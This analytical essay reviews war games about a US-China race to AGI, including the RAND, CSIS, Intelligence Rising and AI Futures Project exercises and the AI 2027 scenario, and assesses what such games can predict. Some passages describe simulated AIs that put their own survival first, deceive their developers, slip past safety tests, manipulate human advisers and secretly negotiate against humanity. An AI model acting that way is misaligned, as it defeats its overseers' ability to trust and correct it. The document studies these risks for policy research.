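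Players considered these responses mutually exclusive, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking Beijing to help it shut down networks. In this scenario, a president who blamed China in the first week would have antagonised the country whose help mattered most in the second week. Waiting was uncomfortable too, because players unsure whether more attacks were coming leaned towards more aggressive action.

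They did find some measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of military command systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. However, Chinese intelligence might mistake a sudden effort to protect military communications for preparation for war.

This complicates Hendrycks and Khoja's view that MAIM can work without clear attribution. They may be right about deterrence before an attack, but Robot Insurgency suggests that the victim's response afterwards depends heavily on whom it blames. If an American training run collapsed during a standoff with China, officials would have to decide whether the cause was sabotage, a software fault or misbehaviour by the model, and China would be the obvious suspect.

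They might also have much less than a week. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from American and Chinese experts whose dialogue helps inform official talks. They say that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, leaders in Washington or Beijing could have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. The experts want both governments to prepare for such cases. Players in all four runs of Robot Insurgency likewise wanted a back channel to Beijing about rogue AI set up in advance.

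Smith and colleagues are unusually open about who played.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |

Only 17 of the 50 players had held the government roles that RAND counted, and the third group was almost entirely analysts. RAND chose its officials partly for their work on or interest in AI, so they may have taken AGI more seriously than a real cabinet would. The players had also agreed to spend two hours on AGI, which makes the game a poor test of whether governments would dismiss the warning altogether.

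RAND's analysts also chose the key issues themselves from notes of the discussions, and the designers changed the scenario slightly between runs. Smith and colleagues report that some concerns came up in all four groups and others in only one or two, but they don't compare the officials' recommendations with the analysts'. The finding about attribution is fairly secure because it appeared in every run. No one knows how often a real committee would choose the aggressive option.

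RAND plans to run the scenario again with extra tools, such as a way for players to trace the attack quickly or ready-made plans for them to criticise. The new runs would show whether better attribution calms the discussion or only helps players agree on a target.

### Trouble at home

A president in such a crisis might also be dealing with unrest. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma 2026) draws on 26 games about economic and social disruption that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026. Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than existing support could handle. The games were not about war with China, but mass unemployment would give a government more reason to fear losing power, which can be a motive for war in Powell's model.

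### Congress against an AI opponent

On 21 July 2026, members of two House committees, one on homeland security and one on competition with China, took part in an exercise run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The members played the American side, and an AI agent called Red Kraken played the Chinese side. The agent had been trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

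CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a crisis over Taiwan in summer 2027. China's largest exercise yet around the island effectively quarantines it, while American intelligence detects preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks that would carry troops and supplies. According to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026), players could not tell whether Beijing meant to coerce Taiwan, blockade it or invade. They had to decide whether moving American forces would deter China or make matters worse.

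Each side distributed tokens among ten targets, five traditional (such as ports and freight railways) and five connected with AI (such as shipment-planning software). A side won a target by placing three more tokens on it than its opponent. In the first move, the American team spread its defences, and Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for roughly three to five days. In the second move, the Americans protected the main transport hubs. Red Kraken attacked ports again, along with the software and computer services that connect shippers with their customers. By the third move, it was corrupting the data that people and AI systems used to schedule and route cargo.

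The rules help to explain the agent's success. Suppose each side has 20 tokens and the defender puts two on each of the ten targets. An attacker who can see this needs five tokens to win a target, so it can win four. Spreading the defence guarantees some losses, and an opponent that moves second can find weak points without any special insight into Chinese strategy. CSIS argues more convincingly that a few days of disruption could be valuable to Beijing, because American leaders would lose time working out whether China was sending a signal, preparing for war or already attacking.

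CSIS also says the game demonstrated how effectively a trained agent can mimic the Chinese government. One game cannot demonstrate that, since nobody knows what Chinese leaders would have done in the same position. CSIS also wants Congress to fund more exercises with such agents, so it has an interest in concluding that they work well. Still, the agent reacted to what the Americans did, which a scripted briefing cannot do.

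The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026) describes an exercise premised on China acquiring AI as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. Michael McCaul, the Republican who led the members' participation, told them China was three to five months behind. That is close to CAISI's July estimate of China's lag in hacking.

After the exercise, McCaul called for "a decisive American lead in the AI race". Members had spent the game defending ports and railways, and the game did not test whether such a lead would make Beijing more cautious or more alarmed. Other members may have drawn different conclusions, but reporters had to leave before play began, so the public record is mainly what the organisers and a few participants chose to share.

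### Hoover and the White House

Jacquelyn Schneider, one of the researchers behind the crisis game about hacking nuclear command systems, directs the Hoover Institution's work on war games. A Hoover Institution briefing for players (2023) describes a hypothetical crisis over Taiwan in April and May 2026. Chinese aircraft, including an unusually large number of bombers, enter Taiwan's air defence identification zone. The United States then announces that it will supply Taiwan with advanced anti-aircraft and anti-ship missiles and other weapons.

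The scenario does not involve AGI, but the announcement creates a familiar kind of deadline. The new missiles would make Taiwan harder to invade once they arrived, so a Chinese government already considering force would have a reason to use it sooner. Officials understand anti-ship missiles far better than they understand superintelligence, and analysts can estimate when a shipment will arrive.

In October 2025, the Hoover Institution held a public panel on how the race for advanced AI might shape future crises between the United States and China. The panellists discussed plausible scenarios, including how AI might stabilise or escalate a conflict, but the event produced no game results.

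The Biden administration had considered the question earlier, with government officials and classified information. In 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, organised a planning exercise in the White House Situation Room on how an AI arms race with China might develop and how the government would respond. Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*, quoting an article in The Verge, says the possibilities ranged from trade wars to real wars and perhaps the arrival of AGI.

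The results are classified, but Sullivan has acknowledged that the exercise did not allow for the possibility that the United States would roll back the tight controls he had imposed on sales of advanced chips to China. The planners apparently treated those controls as permanent. If officials in the Situation Room could overlook a change in their own country's policy, they could easily misjudge a change in Beijing's. Chinese leaders also have one more reason to doubt that an American promise about AI would outlast the president who made it.

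### When China is a script

Fear of AI itself pushed players in two of the RAND scenarios towards cooperation. In Two Moonshots, only those who stressed safety were interested in an understanding with Beijing. In the second turn of Robot Insurgency, when everyone could see that AI agents were out of control, all four groups wanted China's help. That matches the formal models in which shared danger makes restraint easier. But the players in Robot Insurgency agreed only after the disaster. During a race, the danger would still be a prediction, and players in Two Moonshots disagreed about how much weight to give it.

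A scenario also assumes that its crisis will happen. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) argues that AI companies' rehearsals for a catastrophic cyberattack treat disaster as inevitable, and that news media then present these scenarios as evidence of a threat. RAND says it is preparing for crises, not predicting them, which is a fair defence as long as readers don't treat 52 runs as 52 observations of how a crisis would go.

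Nobody played China in the RAND exercises, which is their larger limitation. Chinese actions came from a script, so an American recommendation could not frighten Beijing, reassure it or provoke it into attacking. The exercises are useful evidence of how Americans might deliberate, including the questions they would ask and the beliefs they would disagree about. Researchers need games with players on both sides to see how a standoff might unfold.

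In the second turn of Two Moonshots, an American company has just said that it has AGI and wants the government's support. If Chinese leaders heard of this, it would be worse news for them than the report that alarmed the Americans in the first turn, which concerned a plan rather than a success. The exercise had no Chinese team to decide whether to sabotage the company, so the American players could recommend supporting it without facing that response.

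## Games that play the AI race to its end

RAND's exercises had no Chinese team, but Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures Project's exercises include one. In both, players representing the United States, China and the AI companies make their own moves, and nobody knows beforehand how a game will end. Both groups have run their games dozens of times. RAND has also produced a two-player game, Breakwater.

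### How Intelligence Rising works

Intelligence Rising grew out of an informal role-play that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge tried in 2017. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues explain the rules and describe what happened in 43 games.

The game usually has four teams, which play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents about two years. In each turn, a team chooses two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, and divides its research effort among AI projects. The teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then resolves all their choices at once. A team can keep its actions or its research secret.

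Research follows a technology tree, a chart of which advances a team needs before it can pursue others. One branch covers AI that understands language and the world, and the other covers AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly hard environments. The fourth and highest level contains two systems that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. One is AGI, which in this game means a system that pursues its own goals. The other is a large collection of AI services that together can do the same work. As teams advance, new products create problems such as disinformation, and global stability falls if no team deals with these problems.

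Each team has scores for soft power (influence), hard power (military strength), cyber power and money. If China tries to hack Alphabet, for example, the facilitator compares their cyber power and rolls dice. A team wins by safely building one of the top-level systems, or by leading the next-best team by three points in one score for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero or if a team deploys a top-level system that turns out to be unsafe.

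These rules make a late crisis likely. A three-point lead has to last a full turn, so the other teams know exactly how long they have to break it. The game also ends when somebody wins, so players, like Fearon's gunslingers, don't have to fear punishment afterwards. Some of the aggression in the final turns probably comes from the rules and is weak evidence of how states would behave.

### What happened in 43 games

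Three of the game's designers ran the 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, for almost 200 hours in total. Most of the groups came from universities, training courses, think tanks and AI companies. The project encouraged people to fill in a form about the main events after each game, but they did so for only 17 games. For the study, a fourth author who had not run any games gave each facilitator the forms from their own games. The facilitators separately listed the storylines they had seen recur, then met to group them. The findings are therefore informed recollections, and mostly use words like "often" instead of numbers.

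Technology companies almost always raced each other when research was public. They spent much time telling governments that AI safety mattered, but put most of their own effort into making AI more capable. Near the end they ignored safety or tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy a top-level system whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns. No team said yes, although many players worked on AI risk or were training to.

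Several teams often reached the top of the technology tree in the same final turn. Each then rolled dice to see whether its system was safe, and one unsafe system was enough to make the outcome bad. If each team had an 80% chance of success, two teams would both succeed 64% of the time, and three teams would all succeed about 51% of the time.

In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from finishing. By then, each government was usually working with its own companies as a national bloc. In an example from the study, China and Tencent learn that Alphabet is close to a top-level system and launch a cyber operation to stop or steal the project. China was more likely to attack with armed force when two American companies were racing each other and neglecting safety. Players in second place felt justified in attacking because, with no treaty protecting their independence,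 they saw a rival's success as a threat to their existence.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that war never improved a game's outcome. It destroyed data centres, killed or scattered researchers, and gave the survivors a reason to rush their systems into deployment. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games. All three facilitators became more worried about a direct military conflict over AI.

Their account seems to contradict Burdette and Demelash, who think a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. But Intelligence Rising normally ends when a team deploys AGI, so that team rarely gets the chance to attack a rival that is catching up. The game can show how a country behaves when it is losing the race, but not what the winner would do a few months after winning.

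Military build-ups caused less trouble than cyber build-ups. The facilitators think this may be because armies grow in public, while a team can often gain cyber power through secret actions. Theft of models and research secrets was one of the most common events, and surprisingly often one bloc led in research while the other led in hacking. A theft in the last turn could wipe out the leader's advantage. Sometimes this led to more attacks and sometimes to negotiations. In other games neither side reacted, and both went ahead with their systems.

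### Fighting over chips

In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan, mainly to get computing power, and seized the factories of TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. The seizure set American companies back a long way, but China gained from it only in the games where it restarted production.

In the games, a cut in the supply of chips slowed AI development but did not stop it, and it made the teams trust each other less. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan, for instance, would slow American research and provoke an American response that lowered global stability even when the fighting stayed limited. A government that cut off a rival's chips would therefore gain time but make the rival more hostile. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not think that conflict over Taiwan usually decided the outcome.

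### Later versions

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues published the study in the journal *Futures* in 2025. The designers had already added a "policy tree", a menu of ways to govern advanced AI, but they left the games that used it out of their analysis. A comparison would have shown whether a ready-made list helps players in government roles, who had often struggled to think of effective policies. CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a page from the Cambridge research centre where much of the work took place, lists five versions of the game, including an educational board game.

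Gruetzemacher said in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* that the game's AI race is very sensitive to changes of power in the United States, and hoped to run the game for members of the Trump administration. Labocine's *Intelligence Rising* (2026) describes a British documentary of the same name in which the writer Yuval Harari and leaders from the European Union, China and the United States play a war game about AI. A film can show how such people talk under pressure, but one filmed game adds very little to the counts.

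### The AI Futures Project's exercises

The AI Futures Project's exercise focuses on the last stretch of the race. According to its *About Us* page, the group has run the exercise more than 30 times, each time with eight to 14 players and for about four hours. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

Play begins in April 2027. An American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human, and China has stolen its weights and is running its own copy. The designers chose this starting point because they don't expect major government intervention any earlier, and they assume the theft because they think no AI company will soon be secure enough to keep China out.

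Each player takes a role, such as the American president, the head of the leading company, its safety team, China or the public. Each round lasts half an hour and covers one to three months. The facilitator, known as "Reality", plays the rest of the world and rolls dice when the result of an action is uncertain. One person plays the AI, or all the AIs. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a game with about a dozen people in which Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, took this role. He rolled dice at the start to determine what the AI valued. It would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity, though it was not evil. The AI became more capable every round, and the other players had no direct way of knowing its values.

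The exercise differs from one about two governments because one player represents an AI with aims of its own. That player can advise both sides and may do better if they quarrel.

Most runs end with superintelligence. Every run has included cyberattacks, some have included an invasion of Taiwan, and in a few the conflict grew into a third world war. In other runs, governments hardly noticed what was happening and the leading company ended up with the power. AI Futures Project gives no exact numbers. If "a few" means three, about one run in ten ended in world war. But every run started with a stolen model and research speeding up on both sides, so this is not an estimate of how often an ordinary AI rivalry would end that way.

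### A pause that worked and one that failed

One player has described two games, each a variant of the exercise. The group's confidentiality rules kept the player from saying who else took part.

In the first game, "Plan A", the American government was more competent and much more worried about AI than the player expects a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. China was happy to sign because nearly any deal that gave it a share of the benefits was better than an American victory in the race, which was the alternative.

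In the second game, "Optimal China", China was played as competent and worried about AI, and it would accept neither human extinction nor American dominance. The other players acted roughly as they expected their real counterparts would. China put its resources into safety and into catching up in computing power, but it had nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and did not fear losing control. It could not even win over Brazil, an economic partner that was afraid to oppose the United States, and the AIs won easily.

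If the leading country asks for a pause, it can offer to share what it would have won, while a country that is behind can only ask or threaten. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, thought that China could have played more boldly and pushed for a deal earlier. But the game started only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time. The exercise also sets the AI's goals by chance, so the AIs may have had different goals in the two games, which could explain some of the contrast.

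Force did not solve the problem in "Optimal China". Conventional missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power, which made Taiwan more important because its new chips were now a larger share of what was left. If the world's chips amounted to two years of Taiwanese production, a month's output would add about 4% to the total. If missiles then destroyed three-quarters of those chips, a month's output would add about 17%. So a strike meant to end the race could start a fight over Taiwan.

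The AIs also gained influence through persuasion, well before they were superhuman at it. Eventually everyone with power had an AI adviser, and the AIs exploited conflicts between people to get their own way. The American companies' safety tests didn't catch this because they targeted flagrant misbehaviour, which the AIs avoided. The player doubts that real AIs will be as persuasive. If they are, a president who asked an AI whether to trust a report about China would have to question the AI's advice as well as the report.

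### Breakwater

RAND's Breakwater, from April 2026, is a much simpler game. Two players act as rival AI powers and choose how much to invest, what to keep secret and whether to attack, without knowing how soon the decisive technology will arrive. It has no companies to negotiate with and no AI with its own aims.

That makes Breakwater closer to the formal models than to the cabinet meetings in RAND's other exercises. Intelligence Rising mixes elections, companies, chips and dice, so it is hard to tell which of them caused a war. Breakwater has only two players and three kinds of choice, so researchers could change one thing at a time and compare results over many games. They could vary how well each side sees the other's investment, for example. Debs and Monteiro's model predicts more attacks when investment is easier to hide. A two-player game could test whether people behave that way, though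 its players would not face the real losses of a war.

### *AI 2027*

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a written scenario that drew on more than a dozen exercises with hundreds of people. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses each of its models to help build the next. Early in 2027, China steals the weights of one model, Agent-2. The American president orders cyberattacks in return, but they do little lasting damage because China has moved much of its computing power to a guarded site cut off from the internet. Both countries move forces around Taiwan. OpenBrain then automates most of its research, which makes its progress about ten times faster, according to a summary of the scenario. By late summer, the White House has drawn up plans to attack Chinese data centres in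 case China catches up, Chinese leaders are considering action against Taiwan, and diplomats are thinking about what an arms control treaty might look like.

That autumn, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, has been deceiving them. A committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to keep using it, and the story splits into two endings. In one, they continue, and both countries use AI to build up their armed forces. The American and Chinese AIs then negotiate a peace that suits themselves, and later kill everyone. In the other, the Americans slow down and build safer models. They reach a deal with China enforced by special chips, but the Chinese AI has secretly bargained away China's interests.

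Neither government bombs the other's data centres in either ending. The Americans plan their strikes while they are ahead, to protect their lead, which Burdette and Demelash consider the more likely case. The two governments reach an agreement in both endings, but in the bad one it is worse than useless because the leaders can't check what their own AIs have negotiated.

The scenario in *AI 2027* is detailed enough to read like a forecast, but Kokotajlo and his coauthors call much of it "guesswork". Events in 2025 moved more slowly than in the story, and the exercise now starts later. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, announces a session whose story begins in January 2028, nine months later than before. At that point, an AI works like a remote employee and programs as well as the company's best engineers.

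The AI Futures Project has also published stories with other premises. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, several companies have powerful AIs and the government intervenes more. After an AI causes deaths in a hospital, Congress makes companies give their model weights to the Department of Energy for security tests. In October 2025 the group announced in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* that its next big scenario would set out what the American government should do. It reasoned that many proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they help. This test would be useful for a plan such as MAIM because its supporters would have to describe the specific week in which the threat works.

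The early games shaped *AI 2027*, and the later games start from a point within it, so the scenario and the exercises are not independent evidence. If both contain a theft followed by cyberattacks, that shows mainly that the same group finds the sequence plausible. Agreement with Intelligence Rising is stronger evidence, because other people designed it and it begins years earlier in the race.

### From suspicion to a deal or a war

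The games and the scenario follow roughly the same course, though some steps are much better documented than others.

| Step | Intelligence Rising | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | Teams learn of a rival's progress from published research or by hacking | Each government spies on the other's leading company |
| Demand for information | Rare; teams seldom made audits a priority | Little until diplomats consider a treaty |
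| Covert action | Very common, especially theft | China steals Agent-2, and the United States answers with cyberattacks |
| Public threat | Sometimes a blockade or troop movements, usually over Taiwan | Both countries move forces around Taiwan |
| Deal or force | Late negotiations in some games, attacks in quite a few | Strikes planned but not carried out; a deal in both endings |

Players mostly hacked for information without asking questions first. A government in a real crisis might be expected to ask, but hacking makes sense in a game, where it takes one action and a truthful answer is hard to recognise. As a result, by the time anyone proposed a deal, each side usually had reason to think the other already had access to its computers.

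Cyberattacks appear in nearly all the games, and armed force in a minority. A third of recent Intelligence Rising games included an invasion of Taiwan, mainly over chips. This is the only figure for armed force that resembles a rate. Neither group has published a count of strikes on data centres, which would be the most useful figure for assessing MAIM.

### What changed the outcome

Agreements made the most difference, but only if they came early. In Intelligence Rising, the best endings followed years of growing trust and a treaty with strict verification, or a pause well before anyone could build AGI. When governments negotiated in the final turn, they usually could not agree on terms. When teams did sign a hurried agreement, one of them often broke it, and the game could end in cyberattacks or war within minutes.

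Cheating was common even in the few games with a proper agreement to slow down or build AI jointly. The facilitator asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and made cheating harder if the teams had put work into verification. Usually at least one team with a large research programme cheated. Even if four parties each have an 80% chance of keeping a promise, all four will keep it only 41% of the time. A treaty that collapses after one violation therefore needs either very reliable members or inspections good enough to catch a cheating party before it wins the race.

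The facilitators also came to think that a deal has to protect the loser. Without a promise that both democratic and authoritarian governments could survive, the side in second place feared for its existence and was much more likely to attack. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who live in Britain and the United States, write that they have grown more willing to accept a Chinese victory with such a promise, because that outcome would be far better than a global catastrophe. They admit that nobody knows how to make a winner keep its word. Like Delaney, they suggest building the promise into the AI, but under joint supervision, which would require each country to open its most secret project to its main rival.

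Changes of government in Washington upset several of these arrangements. An American presidential election takes place every second turn, and the facilitator decides the result using dice and the state of the game. When a Republican president succeeded a Democrat, other teams often found that they could no longer rely on earlier agreements. The damage depended on how the players portrayed the new president, and few of them, even among the Americans, were good at switching parties mid-game.

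## How far war games can predict what governments would do

Players who struggle to switch from one American party's viewpoint to the other's may be a poor guide to what a real president would do in a crisis, and an even worse guide to what a Chinese leader would do. But war games can be useful without predicting anything, and some kinds support limited predictions.

### What one game can establish

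*Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* (Goldblum and Reddie, 2023) distinguishes games for teaching, for exploring a problem and for analysis. Nearly all the AGI exercises are exploratory. An exploratory game can reveal a possible move or consequence that planners had missed, which is useful even if it happens in only one game. In one of the AI Futures Project's games, for example, missile strikes on data centres made Taiwan's chip factories more valuable. Games also expose unanswered questions, such as whom an American official would call in Beijing about a rogue AI.

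War games also let researchers watch how people reason. Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that how and why players decide matters as much as what they decide. A researcher can see which intelligence reports a player ignores, or whether being in a team makes people more aggressive, and can ask players about it in the discussion afterwards.

These games do not show how likely an outcome is. Goldblum and Reddie point out that a game played once represents one possible future, and not necessarily the most likely one. A single game also cannot show what caused its outcome. To judge whether AI advisers caused a game to end in war, researchers need to know how often the same game ends in war without them.

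### Why the results may mislead

War-game studies usually include few games. RAND's report on Two Moonshots covered six runs. If each group had a 39% chance of recommending an attack, all six groups would still hold back about one time in 20, so six peaceful runs would rule out very little. With 43 games, a chance of about 7% per group would give the same one-in-20 odds. Both calculations assume that the groups are a fair sample of real cabinets.

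War game players choose to take part, so they are not representative of the people who make decisions in government. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, players of Intelligence Rising tended to be young, well educated, fairly affluent, and from Europe and North America. Those with technical backgrounds concentrated on research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to rules and markets. In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety, which the facilitators think may have reflected a player's own opinions. A real cabinet might not include anyone who cares about AI safety.

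Players also face no real consequences. In a review of research on war games, Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, calls it a leap to assume that players would behave like leaders who might really lose cities. The lack of consequences does not necessarily make players reckless. In a 2018 study of Cold War game records, Reid Pauly found that senior American players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But games do encourage people to act, because waiting for another intelligence report is dull for a player, even when it would be a reasonable choice for a president.

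A war game cannot provide evidence about a question that its rules settle in advance. One of the main disputes about a real crisis is whether a lead in AI would be decisive. In Intelligence Rising, a team wins by safely building a top-level AI system, so a team that doubts the value of being first has little reason to act on its doubt. Players often objected to the idea that one company could grow rich enough to control the future. Gruetzemacher and colleagues discuss this objection under common misconceptions, though they allow that the players may have been realistic.

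War games also need people to decide whether each move works. Tecott warns that these people often work in a hurry, out of sight and with their own aims, and may steer a game where they want it to go. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a huge American military exercise, the retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side and sank much of the American fleet with a surprise attack. The organisers restored the ships and restricted his later moves because thousands of troops were waiting to train, but this made the final American victory poor evidence about a real war. In a game about an AI crisis, a facilitator who thinks data centres are easy to disable will make sabotage look effective.

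Most people who play Chinese leaders in these games are American or European. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that players were less comfortable in Chinese roles. The researchers could not tell whether the players who seemed confident were accurate. Players usually portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about AI safety as the American one. That could be an accurate judgement about Beijing, or what Western players interested in AI safety would do if they governed China.

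War games also compress time, which gives players less chance to change their minds. A minute in the AI Futures Project's game can stand for three days. On the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, most of Kennedy's advisers leaned towards an air strike, but by the end of the week most preferred a blockade. A two-hour game held that first morning, with the same people and the same photographs, might well have predicted an attack.

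Finally, a war game's designers often write the report on it, as they did for Intelligence Rising. Its three facilitators acknowledge this, note that they are similar in age, gender and academic background, and want other teams to run their own games. Until more teams do, it is hard to separate what players did from what the designers expected to see.

### The record of past games

The best-known success is the Sigma series, which the Pentagon ran in the 1960s to study the growing war in Vietnam. The Hoover Institution, which holds documents from six of the games, credits them with predicting when the United States would start bombing North Vietnam and land marines at Da Nang. The games also indicated that the war could require 500,000 American troops and would provoke large protests at home.

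The Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma I 64 Final Report* records that the first game of 1964, held in April, had three teams of about 15 people and two moves. Players concluded that bombing would achieve little, because the Viet Cong needed only about 15 tons of supplies a day. In another game late that summer, General Earle Wheeler led the team that played North Vietnam. *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985) reports that the Americans bombed, Hanoi sent more troops south, and the game ended with South Vietnam worse off than ever. The real bombing campaign began a few months later, with much the same result.

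Some of these successes are less impressive than they sound because the players included officials who were helping to plan the war. A game that correctly predicted the date of a bombing campaign may have drawn on their plans. The prediction about Hanoi is more valuable because Americans correctly worked out how an enemy would respond. A later game in the series, in 1966, began with North Vietnam weakened by famine and agreeing to wind down the war, neither of which happened. This was the game's premise, not its forecast, but anyone counting successes has to decide how to treat such games.

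The prediction was right but made little difference. Robert Johnson, the State Department planner who also doubted the value of attacking China's nuclear programme, ran the study that included the late-summer game. He said officials felt they had no alternative to escalation because they would not accept a negotiated settlement that would probably lead to a Communist takeover. His committee could not offer them another strategy to prevent one.

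Proud Prophet, played in June 1983, tested American plans for nuclear war, including limited strikes meant to make the Soviet Union back down. Paul Bracken, who recorded the game, later wrote that it escalated into a nuclear war whose first exchanges killed half a billion people. Many accounts credit it with turning officials against the idea of a limited nuclear war. Nobody can check whether a real war would have escalated the same way, because none happened. War Room, a publication of the US Army War College, says the declassified report on the game is heavily redacted, and that most of what outsiders know comes from Bracken, another participant and one journalist.

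Some of the assumptions in Intelligence Rising can now be checked against a short record of real events. Its designers made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, partly so that world politics would still look familiar by the end. To their dismay, the faster pace turned out to be more accurate. They were wrong about who would lead, because they built the game around giant companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft and treated start-ups as occasional shocks.

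People remember Sigma for being right and the intelligence estimate on Iraq for being wrong, so a fair test of war games would choose the cases before anyone knew how well the games had done. Kesten Green came close in *Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations* (2002). Green disguised six real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, and asked people to predict the decisions that had ended them. People using their own judgement were right 28% of the time, game theorists 37%, and groups who acted out the conflict 64%. This is good evidence that role-play can improve predictions, but the players chose from short lists of possible decisions, and none of the conflicts was between nuclear powers.

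### Games as experiments

In an experimental war game, many groups play through the same crisis, except that one feature of it is varied at random. If there are enough groups, and those given one version attack more often, that feature is probably the reason.

Goldblum and Reddie used this method to study low-yield nuclear weapons, which are less destructive than ordinary ones. In their game, SIGNAL, cards determine which weapons each player has, so researchers can add or remove one type without changing anything else. They found some support for the theory that low-yield weapons make nuclear use more likely. Schneider and colleagues used the same method in a game about hacking nuclear command systems.

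CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* comes closest to an experiment on an AI crisis. In early 2023, CSIS ran war games with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security, and randomly varied what they knew about how far a rival great power had built AI into its national security system. The differences had no observable effect on the players' strategy. This may mean that experienced officials care less about a rival's AI than writers on the subject expect. But the scenario concerned AI as a military tool, and a rival close to runaway self-improvement might alarm the same players much more.

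Researchers disagree about whether war games can predict anything. *Wargaming for International Relations research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) recommends them for studying rare events, but to explain why something happened rather than to forecast it. Tecott replies that a well-designed game, repeated often enough, should at least improve estimates of which outcomes usually follow from which conditions. Tecott seems right about comparisons between conditions. If 40% of groups attack under a short deadline and 20% under a long one, a short deadline probably makes real governments more willing to attack too. But a real government would not necessarily attack 40% of the time, because the lack of real stakes and the players' keenness could raise or lower both figures.

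### A design for an AI crisis

An experiment on runaway AI could have each group play the president's advisers on the day the intelligence report arrives. Three features seem most worth varying.

| Feature | Half of the groups | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts' confidence that the rival is close | 50% | 90% |
| Time before an attack would be useless | Two weeks | Six months |
| Offer from the rival | None | Inspectors may visit its main data centre |

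These make eight versions of the game. Every group contributes to all three comparisons, so the experiment does not need separate groups for each. Suppose 20% of groups choose sabotage or an attack when the deadline is long and 50% when it is short. By the usual statistical standards, researchers need about 40 groups for each deadline to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That makes 80 groups, or 400 players with five in each group. This is feasible, since Schneider ran an earlier crisis game about a hundred times in two years.

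Researchers need far more groups to study rarer choices. To detect a short deadline raising the share of groups that order an open strike from 10% to 20%, they need about 400 groups, or 2,000 players. They might have to settle for measuring milder choices, such as whether a group asks for strike plans. They would also need more groups to learn whether a deadline matters mainly when the evidence is weak, because that means comparing smaller parts of the sample.

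Before the discussion, each player should privately write down estimates of the chance that the rival is close, the chance that an attack would work, and the harm from each outcome. Researchers could then check whether groups follow the earlier rule for when an attack is worthwhile, or attack even when their own estimates imply that it isn't. They could also check whether discussion makes players more confident without giving them new evidence. It would help to record what further information each group requests, and to have its reasons classified by someone who doesn't know which version of the game it played.

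The rival should follow a script in this first experiment so that every group faces the same behaviour. Later games could use live opponents, ideally Chinese scholars and former officials playing in Chinese. These players would be hard to recruit and might not speak freely, but running the game with more groups of Americans would not show how people in Beijing would read an American threat.

### Language models as players

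Recruiting hundreds of experts for a war game is expensive, while a language model can play the same game hundreds of times in an afternoon. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could replace the experts. In the study, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, responded to a fictional crisis near Taiwan in which an American AI weapon misfires and kills members of China's maritime militia. Three OpenAI models then simulated whole teams in the same crisis, playing 80 games for each set-up.

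The models' choices resembled the humans' overall, but less so in the details. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the humans did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models were not better substitutes. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed, and Lamparth and colleagues describe their discussions as a "farcical harmony". Describing every adviser as a strict pacifist, or every one as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to what the team did. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese ships when the briefing added the president's priorities, even though these included avoiding escalation.

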